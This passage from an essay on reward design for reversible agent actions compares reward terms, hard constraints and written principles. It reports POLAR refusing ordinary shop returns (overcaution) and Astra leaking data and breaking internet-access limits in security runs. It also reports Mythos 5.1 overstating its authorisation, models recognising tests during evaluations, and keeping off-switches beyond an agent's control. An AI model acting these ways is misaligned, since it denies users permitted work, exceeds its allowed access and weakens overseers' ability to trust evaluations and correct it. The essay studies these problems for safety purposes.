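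Only the fourth premise is in dispute. A grader that checks only whether the folder is tidy gives the same score for deleting files with `rm` as for moving them to the trash, and `rm` may be quicker. Earlier Codex models had trouble with users' edits, which suggests that ordinary training left a gap. But Astra took no destructive actions in the office tests after training that covered unauthorised behaviour and good judgement in general, so better general training may make a separate objective unnecessary. To find out, a laboratory could train two otherwise identical models, one with the extra reward and one without, and compare both the damage and the completed tasks. OpenAI's system cards cannot isolate the reward's effect because they compare successive models that differ in many other ways.

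### Objections and replies

An agent can keep everything reversible by doing nothing, so a large penalty for irreversible actions may make it too timid. POLAR's refusals of ordinary shop returns are an example. The developer can avoid much of this by rewarding reversibility only when the agent finishes the task, so that the reward favors the more reversible of the successful routes and never makes failure attractive. When the only route is irreversible, the agent should ask the user first, unless the user has already approved that step.

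An agent that prefers reversible actions could also fill the computer with copies of files. If it backs up the .env file before each of ten edits, it leaves ten more copies of the database password, and any of them could end up in a shared backup. Relative reachability wouldn't count this as harm, because making a copy removes no options. The agent should therefore keep its backups in one protected snapshot store that deletes old versions, and training should penalise copies of secrets left anywhere else. If a user asks the agent to permanently erase a customer's records, the task isn't finished while a copy remains in the trash.

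The agent in the sushi experiment interfered with someone else's meal to keep the world as it was. A coding agent with the same incentive might restore a file that the user had deliberately deleted. OpenAI's simulated user addresses this problem, since the model earns its reward by leaving the user's changes alone. The off-switch result also suggests keeping the switch outside the agent's control, so that the ability to stop the agent doesn't depend on whether the penalty favours stopping it.

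Disclosure is harder to deal with because the agent can't observe what other people know, and a password file looks the same on disk before and after a stranger reads it. The reachability formula covers disclosure in principle, because once a stranger has read a password, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the stranger hasn't. Astra's results show that a model can stop destroying things in a test and still leak data. Training therefore needs a separate penalty for disclosure, and the network rules and credential limits have to stay in place whatever the model has learned.

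People may take less care to avoid mistakes they expect to be able to undo, and an agent trained where rollback always works could do the same. There is little direct evidence of this. Harm rose slightly when Wu, Chen and colleagues let an agent undo its changes, but the rise could have been due to chance. Sorstkins and colleagues' method gives the agent a larger correction when it triggers a rollback, so mistakes are still penalized when they are undone. A developer could also make the undo fail in some training runs and penalize harm that occurs before the reversal.

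Good scores may also come from models that recognise a test. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed these signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, but removing those tasks can't account for suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there were weak evidence of good alignment. Records from real use are better evidence, particularly sessions that users interrupted or had to repair, but they are slower to collect and don't capture all damage.

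Careful reward design seems able to address the objections about excessive caution and needless copies. Disclosure still limits what the objective can achieve, because disclosed information can't be taken back, and the results are harder to measure when agents recognize that they are being tested.

### Reward, constraint or written principle

A developer can express the preference in three ways.

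| Form | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward term | Training subtracts points for lost options | Can weigh a loss against the value of the task | Someone has to set the size of the penalty, and the model may learn to exploit the measure |
| Hard constraint | The agent may never take certain actions | Predictable, and easy to enforce with software outside the model | Also blocks legitimate irreversible work |
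| Written principle | The model learns or receives a rule in ordinary language and applies it | Can take the user's wishes and the situation into account | The model may misread the rule or argue its way around it |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with constraints using the example of an agent asked to make an omelette. If the starting state must always remain reachable, the agent can never break an egg. A reward term instead lets the value of the omelette outweigh the loss of the egg. But it might also let a valuable enough task outweigh a customer's privacy, so a fixed limit is better for protecting privacy.

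Written rules can have a large effect. The confirmation policy cut Sol's unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. In the security exercises, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Even two failures in 500 would be too many if each could expose a company's data to the public. Mythos 5.1 overstated its authorisation in some cases, which shows how a model can get around a rule that depends on what the user has allowed.

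The forms work best together, with each handling the decisions it suits. Suppose the developer with the example laptop asks an agent to free disk space. A trained preference could lead it to compress old logs and move unused downloads to the trash before it considers erasing anything. A constraint in the storage service would prevent it from deleting the backups, even if it had concluded they were redundant. If it then found an export of customer records that the company had promised to destroy, a written principle could help it recognize that keeping a recoverable copy would be wrong and that it should ask the developer before permanently erasing the file.
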